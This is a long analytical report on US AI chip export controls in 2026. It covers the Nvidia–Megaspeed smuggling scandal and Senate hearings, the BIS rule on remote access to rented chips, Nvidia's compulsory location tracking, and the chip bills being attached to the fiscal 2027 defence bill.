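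When asked about the spying allegations at the end of October, Trump said he "didn't know about the specific thing". The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that about a year earlier intelligence officials had told him that Beijing was getting reports from someone with direct access to Huang, and that Huang did not know. Trump's statement and the report could both be true if the briefing did not name the person.

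Warren called the affair a corruption scandal. Huang confirmed to the senators a $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* dates the donation to a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. Trump also holds millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Huang testified that he did not know of the shares and did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for helping him get his job back. The timing justifies asking whether the donation bought the decision, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

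### Lutnick and the subpoena

On 12 November Mast asked Kessler to appear at a House hearing on 3 December about smuggling and reports of corporate interference in enforcement. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Scott invited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. A week later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, urged Scott to call Bessent too and question the officials together, which would have made it harder for each department to blame the other. Scott was willing to do so.

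Lutnick had his own reasons to expect a difficult hearing. The New York Times reported that he had tried to weaken the limits on AI chip sales to China. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, it also reported that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, was due to run a new data centre in Malaysia that was expected to serve a Chinese technology group. No official inquiry has confirmed these claims. The joint statement praised Lutnick's "excellent work" and cited 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations under Trump, none of whom was a Megaspeed defendant.

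Lutnick first agreed to testify, but on 1 December Kennedy said that Lutnick had backed out, and Scott warned that he was prepared to compel him. Semafor reported that the White House had told Lutnick he could not appear. The White House denied this, and an official said that Lutnick would accept a new date. The next day senators learned that Lutnick planned a closed interview on 17 December, and several objected. That evening he posted: "I have nothing to hide. See you on the 17th!" Infobae's *El Senado ordenará comparecer al secretario de Comercio si no acude* (2026) gives a day-by-day account.

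At the end of Huang's hearing, the committee approved by voice vote a motion from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, that lets Scott subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*. A Commerce spokesperson said that Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about BIS's work on diversion, including the Megaspeed case. Kennedy had already said he wanted to ask how advanced chips were still reaching China after Congress had spent billions of dollars to keep them out, and whether Nvidia and the commerce secretary were "on board" with stopping it.

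## November 2026: new rules on rented chips and compulsory tracking by Nvidia

Megaspeed's business with Alibaba depended on a gap in the export rules. Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad without the licence they needed to buy them. On 15 November 2026, three days after Huang resigned, BIS announced a rule to restrict such rentals. It took effect on 19 November.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained two days earlier about Commerce's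 delay in listing Megaspeed.

### Who uses the computing power

Until November, whether a chip shipment needed a licence depended mainly on where it was going and who owned the company receiving it. Now it also depends on who uses the chips' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a restricted company. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

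Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance, which BIS also used as a measure in its H200 rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that 12 million equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or roughly 16,000 per chip. Nvidia's top Blackwell chips have a TPP of at least 21,000 each, so 572 of them would exceed the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

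Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether any of them are ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This goes further than the 2025 guidance, which only warned sellers not to "self-blind". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must tell the buyer that renting too much computing power to restricted companies later would require one.

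The rules make an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The data centre may provide computing power for such a system without a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the system must do nothing else and that the exception excludes anything that generates new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 chips to rank its products but would lose the exception if it also used them to run a chatbot.

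The rule also requires a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions among preapproved entities.

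This part of the rule does more against smuggling than the limits on renting do. The alleged Supermicro scheme relied on licence-free sales to a South-East Asian firm. A seller now has to apply before shipping to such a firm in any of the five countries, so BIS will see the buyer's name and can attach conditions. A dishonest buyer can still lie on the application, but BIS will have a record of where the machines were supposed to go. BIS could also make location checks a licence condition, as the House Select Committee on China proposed in April 2025, and this would now cover far more sales. Smugglers may switch to countries outside the list, although the Secretary of Commerce can add to it.

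The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted places to use advanced factories in third countries, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A rented cluster in Malaysia

Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example keeps all 10,000 of its chips near Kuala Lumpur, and all are H200s it bought before the rule. In December 2026 it rents 500 of them to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a language model. At 16,000 per chip, the 500 chips total 8 million, so the rental needs no licence.

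In January the customer asks for 400 more. The total would rise to 14.4 million, and the Malaysian company would need a licence before providing them, even though no chips would move. BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this applies to whoever has the equipment, even if someone else imported it.

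The company might try to split the order, with 450 chips in Kuala Lumpur and 450 in Johor. Each site would provide only 7.2 million, but the rule adds up "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance work between them. Two separately run sites would apparently stay under the limit, so Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, though training one large model across them would be difficult.

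The rule is less clear about several Chinese customers at one site. If one rents 500 chips and an unrelated company rents 400, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the text does not settle whether the operator has to add the two totals together. At a large data centre with dozens of small Chinese clients, the answer could determine whether the operator needs a licence.

If a Singaporean intermediary rents 900 chips to train a model for the Chinese company, the rule still applies as long as the supplier or operator knows about it. It also applies if the intermediary only provides models to the Chinese company. The Malaysian operator therefore has to ask its customers about their own customers, and its existing contracts may not require them to answer.

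If the Chinese company had been renting all 900 chips before the rule came out, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then would not be enough. An operator that misses the deadline and keeps renting out the chips may face "future export restrictions", which could make it hard to buy its next generation of chips. It would need a licence for those anyway, because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

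### Did Commerce have the power?

The Export Control Reform Act covers the shipment or transmission of items, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity involves neither. The rule avoids this problem for new chips by regulating their shipment and making the licence depend on how the buyer will use them. For chips already abroad, BIS relies on the Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. That argument is reasonable when an operator takes on a Chinese customer after the rule.

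The legal basis for requiring a licence is weaker for older contracts. If the Chinese company had been renting the same 900 chips since 2024, nobody would have shipped them or changed their use in November 2026. BIS still wants the operator to obtain a licence, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to send chips to a third country "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now argues that this includes chips whose computing power went to such an entity. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) mocks the claim because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents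 but did not tell bona fide data centre operators to stop work.

According to WilmerHale, the older requirement applies when, for example, a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. This could matter for Megaspeed, depending on how much of its capacity Alibaba used and what Megaspeed's suppliers knew when they shipped the machines.

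The Remote Access Security Act would give the limits on renting chips a firmer legal basis. The House had passed it, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Congress has described the act as extending export law to foreign adversaries' use of American technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. Commerce could then regulate the rental itself, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. Officials would still have to decide which customers to restrict and how much computing power to allow them.

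BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. An operator fighting a penalty could cite this as evidence that the rule exceeds the agency's authority, although agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. Challenging the rule before a penalty is imposed would be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the law companies usually use to take agencies to court.

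### Nvidia stops making it optional

Nvidia began to demand more of its customers before the rule came out. In early November, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg) reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so cloud companies had a strong reason to enrol. Other customers could still decline. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol, and it did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

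Nvidia had also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and required that customers outside China account for at least 51% of the computing services that a cloud provider sold. In Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, the 51% instead has to come from "non-Chinese companies". The two versions could treat a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba differently, because it is outside China but has a Chinese parent.

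Nvidia may have chosen 51% to keep Chinese customers below the 50% that BIS cites for a "primary" remote user. Its limit was much looser than the Commerce rule. A data centre with 10,000 H200s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, more than six times the new threshold. Nvidia's limit would have been as strict only for data centres with fewer than about 1,530 H200s.

On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader programme to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia would also continue visiting customers to check that chips were still where they were allowed to be.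 It promised to apply the Commerce rule worldwide and supported legislation to authorise it.

Huang had told reporters in the autumn that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but later conceded that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. Enrolment could help in such cases, because a customer that shut out inspectors would still have to explain why if its chips stopped reporting. But Fleet Intelligence monitors hardware, not the customers who rent it, so a rented chip reports the same location whoever logs in. To comply with the Commerce rule, Nvidia and its customers would have to check contracts, ownership records and actual use.

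### How much the programme covers

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Megaspeed alone may have imported nearly 150,000 chips, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is more than four times the number in the programme.

The programme's GPUs are a tiny share of all AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if every GPU in the programme were a B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s, together they would equal 250,000 H100s, or about 1% of that total. Their share of Nvidia's own sales would be somewhat higher, because the total includes other makers' chips, but counting Nvidia's 2026 sales would lower it.

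The new requirement should raise that number. But it applies only to neoclouds, so a university, a telecoms company or a distributor holding servers for resale could apparently still go without the software. American neoclouds are also exempt, although the chips in the Texas smuggling case came from a supplier in North Carolina.

Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a neocloud that refuses, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* notes. Nvidia could refuse to sell the neocloud more chips, as it did with Megaspeed, but the neocloud might be able to buy them from a distributor. Nvidia could also withhold technical support. Its wording suggests that customers would show the location data to BIS during an audit. It is unclear whether Nvidia would alert officials on its own if a chip went missing between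 audits.

### New posts at Nvidia

Nvidia also announced that a new chief compliance officer will oversee export controls and report to both the chief executive and the board. The company was considering outside candidates for the job. It said a new vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses the risks of products, services and customers.

Nvidia's chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, counts this as a third new post, but David Reber already held the title in August 2025, when he wrote Nvidia's blog post against kill switches.

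The compliance officer's reporting line to the board is the most useful of these changes, because Huang had told the board nothing about his relationship with Alice Huang while Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed. An officer who answered only to him would have been in a difficult position if the customer's connection to him had come up. The board had already set up its own committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. The new posts may not lead Nvidia to turn away more buyers. That will depend on whether the compliance officer can stop a sale that the sales department wants.

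### Server makers and other chip companies

Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers, which also came under pressure. In *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries in the Commerce rule. If the reports are right, the pause was stricter than the rule, which allows sales there with a licence.

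Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that Blackwell servers Bloomberg had found at a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, but it did not name the customer. Bloomberg reported that the data centre had links to Alice Huang. As Gigabyte's answer shows, a server maker can sometimes trace a machine to its first buyer once someone has found it. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep a central register, which would let officials do this without asking each manufacturer.

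Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its GPUs there, to help prevent illegal reexports. He had also said that data centres in Malaysia would have to declare their GPU imports and electricity use. Power readings could help expose dummy servers, which use little or no electricity, although an operator could hide this by running other equipment.

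Nvidia's requirement does not apply to AMD's or Intel's chips, but the Commerce rule does if they are powerful enough. A neocloud that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence could try to buy AMD chips instead, but AMD would then have to ask about its customers before shipping them. Dell, Supermicro and other server makers must do the same when they export or reexport covered machines. The Commerce rule also partly meets a call in the House in August 2026 for chipmakers to check their customers, since suppliers that don't ask now risk liability under export law.

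### What changed Nvidia's policy?

Members of Congress had been demanding location checks since spring 2025, prosecutors had announced several smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026, and the Commerce rule and the scandal came within weeks of each other. The effects of these events are therefore hard to separate, but the dates rule out some explanations.

| Date | What Nvidia did | What had happened by then |
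|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Chip Security Act introduced in May; Commerce requested Nvidia's records the same month |
| December 2025 | Confirmed that it had built optional location software | White House and bipartisan calls for tracking; smuggling charges in Florida |
| May 2026 | Released the software to all data-centre customers, still optional | House committee approved the Chip Security Act; Supermicro charges |
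| Early November 2026 (reported) | Tied partner status to enrolment, cut its buyer list and set the 51% limit | Reports on Alice Huang from 29 October |
| 17 November 2026 | Set up the board committee | Huang's resignation; Commerce rule announced |
| 30 November 2026 | Made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds and announced the new posts | Megaspeed on the Entity List; Huang due to testify the next day |

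The scandal cannot have prompted the software, which Nvidia demonstrated privately in 2025 and released to everyone in May 2026. The bills are a more likely reason, though Nvidia also wanted a monitoring product to offer data centres. It is less clear what prompted the measures reported in early November. Tom's Hardware gives no date for the decisions, so Nvidia may have made them before the reports about Alice Huang appeared.

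The bills and the criminal cases had not been enough to make Nvidia require the software. It was still optional when Nvidia released it in May, several weeks after the Supermicro charges and the House committee's vote. Nvidia extended the requirement to every foreign neocloud only after Huang's resignation and the Commerce rule, the day before Huang was due to testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, also connected the announcement with his appearance before Congress.

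The Commerce rule gave Nvidia a separate business reason to act. Nvidia's sales in five countries now needed licences, and BIS would be more likely to approve a buyer that could prove where its existing chips were. The rule is also a better explanation than the scandal for the checks on customers, because suppliers that fail to ask about a data centre's clients now face a presumption of knowledge. But the rule does not explain why Nvidia applied its software requirement to neoclouds in places such as Europe and Japan, where most sales still needed no licence. That was probably a response to pressure from Congress, where lawmakers wanted Nvidia to show that it could locate its chips wherever it had sold them.

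## June to December 2026: how the bills reached the defence bill

While Nvidia was making its software compulsory, congressional leaders were considering attaching three export-control bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. By 3 December leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three, according to unnamed people who described the private negotiations to Bloomberg. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

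### Missing from the House bill

Each chamber writes its own NDAA, and negotiators then merge the two into a final bill that both must pass. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the Senate committee approved its own a week later (Everstine, *Senate Armed Services Panel Targets Industry In NDAA Proposal*). On 17 June more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked the leaders of both parties to add five AI export provisions to the NDAA (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026).

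Later that month Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House bill, and Mast offered the AI OVERWATCH Act. The defence bill that the House passed contained nothing comparable, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Opposition from members was probably not the reason, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 and the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2.

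The bills did better in the Senate. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to put Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, a large package of changes that a bill's managers assemble for the chamber to adopt together. *Tech* (2026), a press report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, revealed in mid-July that the package also included the other two bills. Rocco welcomed the news in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, on behalf of an advocacy group that supported the bills.

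On 14 July, however, Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate's defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The bill then stalled until after the November elections. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved.

Inclusion in the manager's amendment did not guarantee that the chip bills would become law. The GAIN AI Act had been in the equivalent package a year earlier, and the Senate had passed that defence bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), but negotiators then dropped the act. As of 23 November 2026, the Senate amendment was still only a proposal, and *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026) shows that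 trade associations were opposing an unrelated section of it on intellectual property. Neither chamber had passed the chip provisions in a defence bill, so whether they became law depended on what the leaders would accept.

### The White House and Xi's visit

The administration had not publicly stated its views on the bills by mid-July. Semafor later reported that the bills faced opposition from the White House and the technology industry.

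Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September to press for votes on the bills. In July they had helped to delay the defence bill that was meant to carry them. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that included technology executives. She said that Jensen Huang, whom Trump had invited to join him on a trip to China in May, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

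Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad. The Biden administration had allowed Nvidia to sell weaker chips in China. Desai also called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history. That is hard to reconcile with the record, because by September the Trump administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and eased the terms for H200s, though it had also prosecuted smugglers. Desai did not address whether Congress should write the limits into law.

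The White House had a harder time opposing the parts that matched its own policy. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells or the newer Vera Rubin chips, and a ban on selling them would put that into law. But it would also stop him from changing his mind or offering the chips to Beijing in a negotiation. Commerce's November rule had also begun to restrict remote access, but the administration could relax that rule on its own, which it could not do with a statute.

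### From the scandal to Scott's assent

After the reports about Alice Huang, congressional leaders began to endorse restrictions openly. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for them, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Thune also supported a Senate investigation of Huang's possible influence on chip policy, as Mollenkamp reported on the day Huang resigned. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for export controls in the final bill. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Schumer cited the decision that day as a reason for Congress to act.

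Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, first signalled public support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that he gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Her sources said the three bills had changed little in the negotiations and that the leaders might release the whole package within days.

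### The reported terms

| Bill | Earlier version | Version reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Two-year ban on Blackwell-class chips for China | Ban of at least 18 months, plus limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Location verification for every covered chip (2025); audits, attestations or timed messages (2026) | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory monitoring |
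| MATCH Act | Would stop toolmakers servicing restricted machines in China | Toolmakers may service them with US permission |

The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act was cut from two years to 18 months in July, when the Senate's managers put the bill in their amendment. If Trump signed the defence bill in late December and the 18 months ran from that day, the ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. A two-year ban would have lasted until the final month of his term. The cut could therefore return the decision on Blackwells to Trump instead of his successor.

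But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a tougher, updated draft in which the ban on the most advanced chips would be permanent and would also cover remote use. The negotiators may have rejected the permanent ban and returned to the July compromise, or the ban may continue in some form after 18 months, since Eastland wrote "at least". The published text is needed to confirm either.

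Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, backs the remote-access limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act. They could fix the weakest part of Commerce's November rule, which relies on an old law about shipping goods to regulate rented computing power. How much they would fix depends on the wording, because a statute that only banned access to the most advanced chips would leave the rest of the rule dependent on the old law. The separate Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

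It is also unclear from the reports whether Congress would still review licences for weaker chips such as the H200. That was the original purpose of Mast's bill, which would have required notice to Congress and a 30-day wait. Eastland's account of the agreed version mentions neither. American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bill, emphasised a different safeguard in the Senate's version, a requirement that sales of these chips not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply.

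Licensing records that Mast released on 19 November show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies, and the certification in Mast's June text would probably rule them out if the final bill keeps it.

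The Chip Security Act seems to have kept the compromise its House sponsors made in 2025. "Inventory monitoring" presumably means counting chips, so Commerce could still accept audits or certified counts instead of an electronic check. Warren said anyone should be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to, and the 2026 House texts required no more than that. Neither a count nor an electronic check would physically stop a diversion, although Eastland says the mechanisms can prevent one.

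Cotton's bill required exporters to report diverted chips, while Huizenga's June text let the Commerce Department decide whether to require this. The wording the negotiators chose will determine whether sellers must report chips they discover are missing.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would make it harder for Chinese factories to produce replacements for American chips. It is a response to the claim that denying China those chips only helps Huawei, and is not about smuggling. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced it with Schumer, the Idaho Republican Jim Risch and the Democrat Andy Kim.

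Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. The leading supplier is the Dutch company ASML. Its top models work with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let Chinese customers buy them since 2019. Four years later it also stopped sales to China of the best older models, which work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The MATCH Act would cover most of the remaining DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

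American officials would first give allied governments eight months to adopt the restrictions themselves. If the eight months began with a signature in late December 2026, they would end in late August 2027. Washington would then impose its own controls on the equipment of companies whose governments had not acted, which is one reason the Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf.

Chinese factories have been buying chipmaking machines while they can. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC has to process about twice as many wafers for the same output.

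If China's existing DUV machines are already near their limit, as one analyst at the broker Bernstein believes, a ban on more of them would keep Huawei's output low. But China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, a mature type used in cars and household electronics. Without new DUV machines it could not expand that production, and manufacturers elsewhere would face tighter supplies. The act could therefore hurt buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

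Toolmakers would lose money too. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share for Applied Materials of the US and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Part of that revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China had already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and a ban would give Chinese factories more reason to buy from them.

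The change on servicing addresses a practical objection from critics. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein warned that if ASML had to stop maintaining its machines in China, a Chinese rival could hire its local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Under the reported text, ASML could keep servicing the machines with US permission. The executive branch would again make the decision, so servicing could continue much as before or stop almost completely, depending on who reviews the applications.

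### Why 2026 differed from 2025

The Hindustan Times article gives most of the credit to the scandal, saying the bills had stalled for more than a year until Alice Huang's affair. The dates only partly support this. The three bills were in the Senate's manager's amendment by mid-July, three and a half months before the public read about her in the New York Times. They already had support from conservative organisations as well as Democrats. American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to Johnson and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, that letting adversaries buy advanced chips and tools was "dangerous and shortsighted". The foundation published the letter as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*.

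The scandal probably mattered most in the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed in 2025. Nvidia led the lobbying that year with White House support, and Huang met Trump before the act was dropped from the bill. In 2026 the company was answering letters, subpoenas and questions about its own compliance. Huang conceded under oath that smugglers were moving its chips, which made it harder to argue that the problem was not real. Johnson and Thune expressed support in November, and Scott gave his approval on the morning of the hearing.

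Democrats also won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. The Business Times argues that this gave Republican leaders an incentive to set their own terms before January. This is plausible, since Mast and Scott would lose their chairmanships and Democrats were promising to investigate the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Delay also became less useful to Nvidia's lobbyists, because the next Congress would be led by people who wanted the same bills or stricter ones.

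The sponsors had also made the bills easier to accept. By the negotiations, a data centre might satisfy the Chip Security Act with an audit, the Blackwell ban was shorter, and toolmakers had a way to keep servicing their machines. It is impossible to say how much each change helped, but the GAIN AI Act would have affected sellers' daily business more, because it applied to how chipmakers handled every foreign order while American customers were waiting.

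Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, suggested a bargain in which Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers would get more control over chips. Before Scott's assent became known, Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nobody has produced evidence of such a bargain, and the leaders had reasons to support the bills without one.

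### The remaining objections

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, led the industry's opposition. In a letter of 3 September, it urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even the "impression" of growing government control over American technology would lead foreign buyers to distrust American products and make it harder for American diplomats to promote them.

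That argument does not depend on how a location check works, so redesigning the bill could not fully answer it. It weakened somewhat on 30 November, when Nvidia told foreign neoclouds to install software that reports their chips' location for US audits. ITI's members can still say that customers resent a government order more than a supplier's condition. But the industry had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, and Nvidia was now praising its software as a "new piece of technology".

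Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI called the 18-month ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Eighteen months is a very long time for a chip seller, because Nvidia is already selling the generation after Blackwell and demand for the older chips will be lower in 2028. The sponsors would regard that as the point of the ban. Anthropic left ITI over the group's opposition to the three bills, according to an ITI spokesperson.

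The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* argues that a congressional veto over chip sales would cost American companies revenue they need for research and would help Beijing's campaign for domestic chips. It notes that Chinese regulators have discouraged purchases of foreign chips. That weakens the point about revenue, since Nvidia cannot lose sales that Beijing blocks. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The argument is stronger when applied to the future, because a law would keep Nvidia out of China even if Beijing became willing to buy. Huang told House investigators on 1 December that shutting his company out would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow.

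Nvidia has also said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but that does not rule out a military laboratory using chips that a university or cloud company bought. China's government objected that these and similar bills would undermine the international trade order and disrupt semiconductor supply chains. The complaint about supply has some basis for the MATCH Act and mature chips, but much less for a rule that Commerce could satisfy by counting servers.

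### Votes and a signature

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted higher defence spending and money for the Iran war. Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century. But Trump vetoed one in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day 2021.

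The calendar would make a second override difficult. If Congress sent the president the bill on 18 December, he could wait until 30 December to veto it, and the House and Senate would then have four days to find two-thirds majorities before the new Congress began on 3 January. If they failed, the bill would expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce their measures.

Disputes unrelated to chips could also hurt the chip provisions. Twelve senators, including Warren, wanted the leaders to remove provisions expanding military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the leaders refused, Warren would have to decide whether to vote against a defence bill containing all three export-control measures she supported.
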